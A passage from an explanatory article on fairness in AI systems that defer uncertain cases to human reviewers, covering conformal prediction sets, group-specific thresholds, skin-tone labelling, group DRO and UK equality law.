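Sending a case to a person reduces errors only if the person decides better than the model would have. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how much conformal prediction sets help people decide, in trials with 600 paid participants. The three tasks were to identify an occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a short biography, and an emotion from a recording. Some participants got no help, some got ordinary conformal sets, and some got sets calibrated separately for each group of people shown or described.

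Separate calibration widened the gap between the most and least helped groups in all three tasks. In the photograph task, it cut the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 points, but raised the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Ordinary sets multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.34 for photographs of younger people and 1.08 for those of older people, compared with 1.37 and 0.91 under separate calibration. The result for older people could be due to chance.

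The likely reason is that the model is less accurate on the harder group, so that group's sets need more labels to reach 90%, and a long list gives a reviewer little help. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for sets of equal size. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Beyond Procedure*, which reports larger tests that used language models in place of human participants. They favour calibrating by clusters of similar labels, with the same thresholds for all demographic groups, which reduced differences in set size.

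Neither study tested experts or face matching. Face search results are hard to review because the software has already selected the people who look most similar. Human involvement did not prevent the documented wrongful arrests in the United States.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of involving a reviewer in decisions about loans and criminal sentences. The system can withhold an uncertain prediction or show it with a warning. When predictions are withheld, some people get a quick and consistent assisted decision while others wait for an official whose judgement may vary. Warnings keep everyone in the same process, but a prejudiced reviewer could use one as a reason to overrule a favourable prediction. The paper cites research in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

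Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding outputs could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. In the example above, the operator would have to justify flagging 30% of the minority by showing that unaided reviewers make fewer errors on those cases and that less harmful options, such as recalibration or warnings, would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues consider warnings easier to defend, but say it is unclear whether they improve decisions.

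*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve. One safeguard is to record every score and flag, along with the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, as Sargeant and colleagues recommend. Auditors could then compare flag rates across groups, if the operator knew which group each person belonged to.

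### Choosing a response

**Group-specific thresholds** are the quickest remedy because they don't change the model. With one threshold for everyone, the heart-attack model missed about one in four past heart attacks in women and one in nine in men. Separate thresholds for women and men cut the average gap in detection from 12.8 points to 1.3, while the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell only from 67.9% to 66.3%. But the gap between the sexes in how often a positive result was right grew from 3.8 points to 7.0. Removing sex from the model left a larger detection gap than separate thresholds did, at 4.3 points, because other features partly stand in for sex, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues explain.

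Equalising flag rates is a different goal and can harm the minority. To lower the minority's flag rate in the first table to 5%, the operator would flag 50 people instead of 300. Even if all 50 were errors, the other 100 errors would go unflagged, and 10.5% of the minority's unflagged outputs would be wrong instead of 4.3%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires group labels. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends using a classifier to label skin tone, and cites balanced accuracy above 95%. That may not be accurate enough when one group is rare. If 50 of 1,000 images show dark skin and the classifier labels 95% of each group correctly, it will label about 48 dark-skinned images and about 48 light-skinned images as dark, so about half of the images labeled dark will be mislabeled.

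*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) calls skin-tone types and ethnicity labels inconsistent and reductive, since skin colour varies continuously. The choice of categories also changes the measured bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), the gap between one model's best and worst group detection rates was 26.0 points with three skin-tone groups and 35.3 with six. Some increase is to be expected, because splitting groups can widen this gap but cannot narrow it.

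Group labels raise legal problems too. UK law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold that ignores group membership is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. A threshold that explicitly depends on race is more likely to count, although they list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to withholding. The UK's stricter rules on fully automated decisions apply only to decisions that use sensitive categories of data, including ethnicity.

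Some methods try to avoid group labels. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, train a network to find the part of a calibration set where conformal sets most often miss the true label. It could find, for example, that a model fails on white women and Black men, which neither race nor gender alone would reveal. The method then enlarges the sets for likely members of that group. This restores coverage, but larger sets made the help less useful in Cresswell and colleagues' trials.

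*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining less on small groups. When a small group has too little data, the method relies on the broader groups its members belong to, and it abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This spares small groups many of the extra checks, but it would be risky where a small group differs from the broader ones, as Black women did in the police tests.

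Collecting more data addresses the cause if the group has too few examples. It requires finding people from the group who agree to take part and labelling their images correctly. A developer can roughly estimate the benefit beforehand by training one model on half of the group's existing images and another on all of them. If flags and errors are about as common with both, more images of the same kind will probably not help much. The group may instead have ambiguous cases or poor photographs, which call for better measurements.

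**Retraining** can make better use of the data a developer already has, for instance by showing the model rare examples more often. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. Accuracy became much more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. Group DRO needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use, so an operator wouldn't have to classify each new person. It also needs enough examples to learn from, and can't help a group that is absent from the training data.

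Not deploying the system is sometimes the best choice, particularly if reviewers do no better than the model on the cases it flags. The decision must then be made another way, which may be slower or just as biased. A narrower option is to avoid using the system only where it adds little. A clinic that would have to review 71% of its older patients anyway could review all of them, though this would again put one group through a separate process.

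The law in Britain also requires public bodies to make checks before deployment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.
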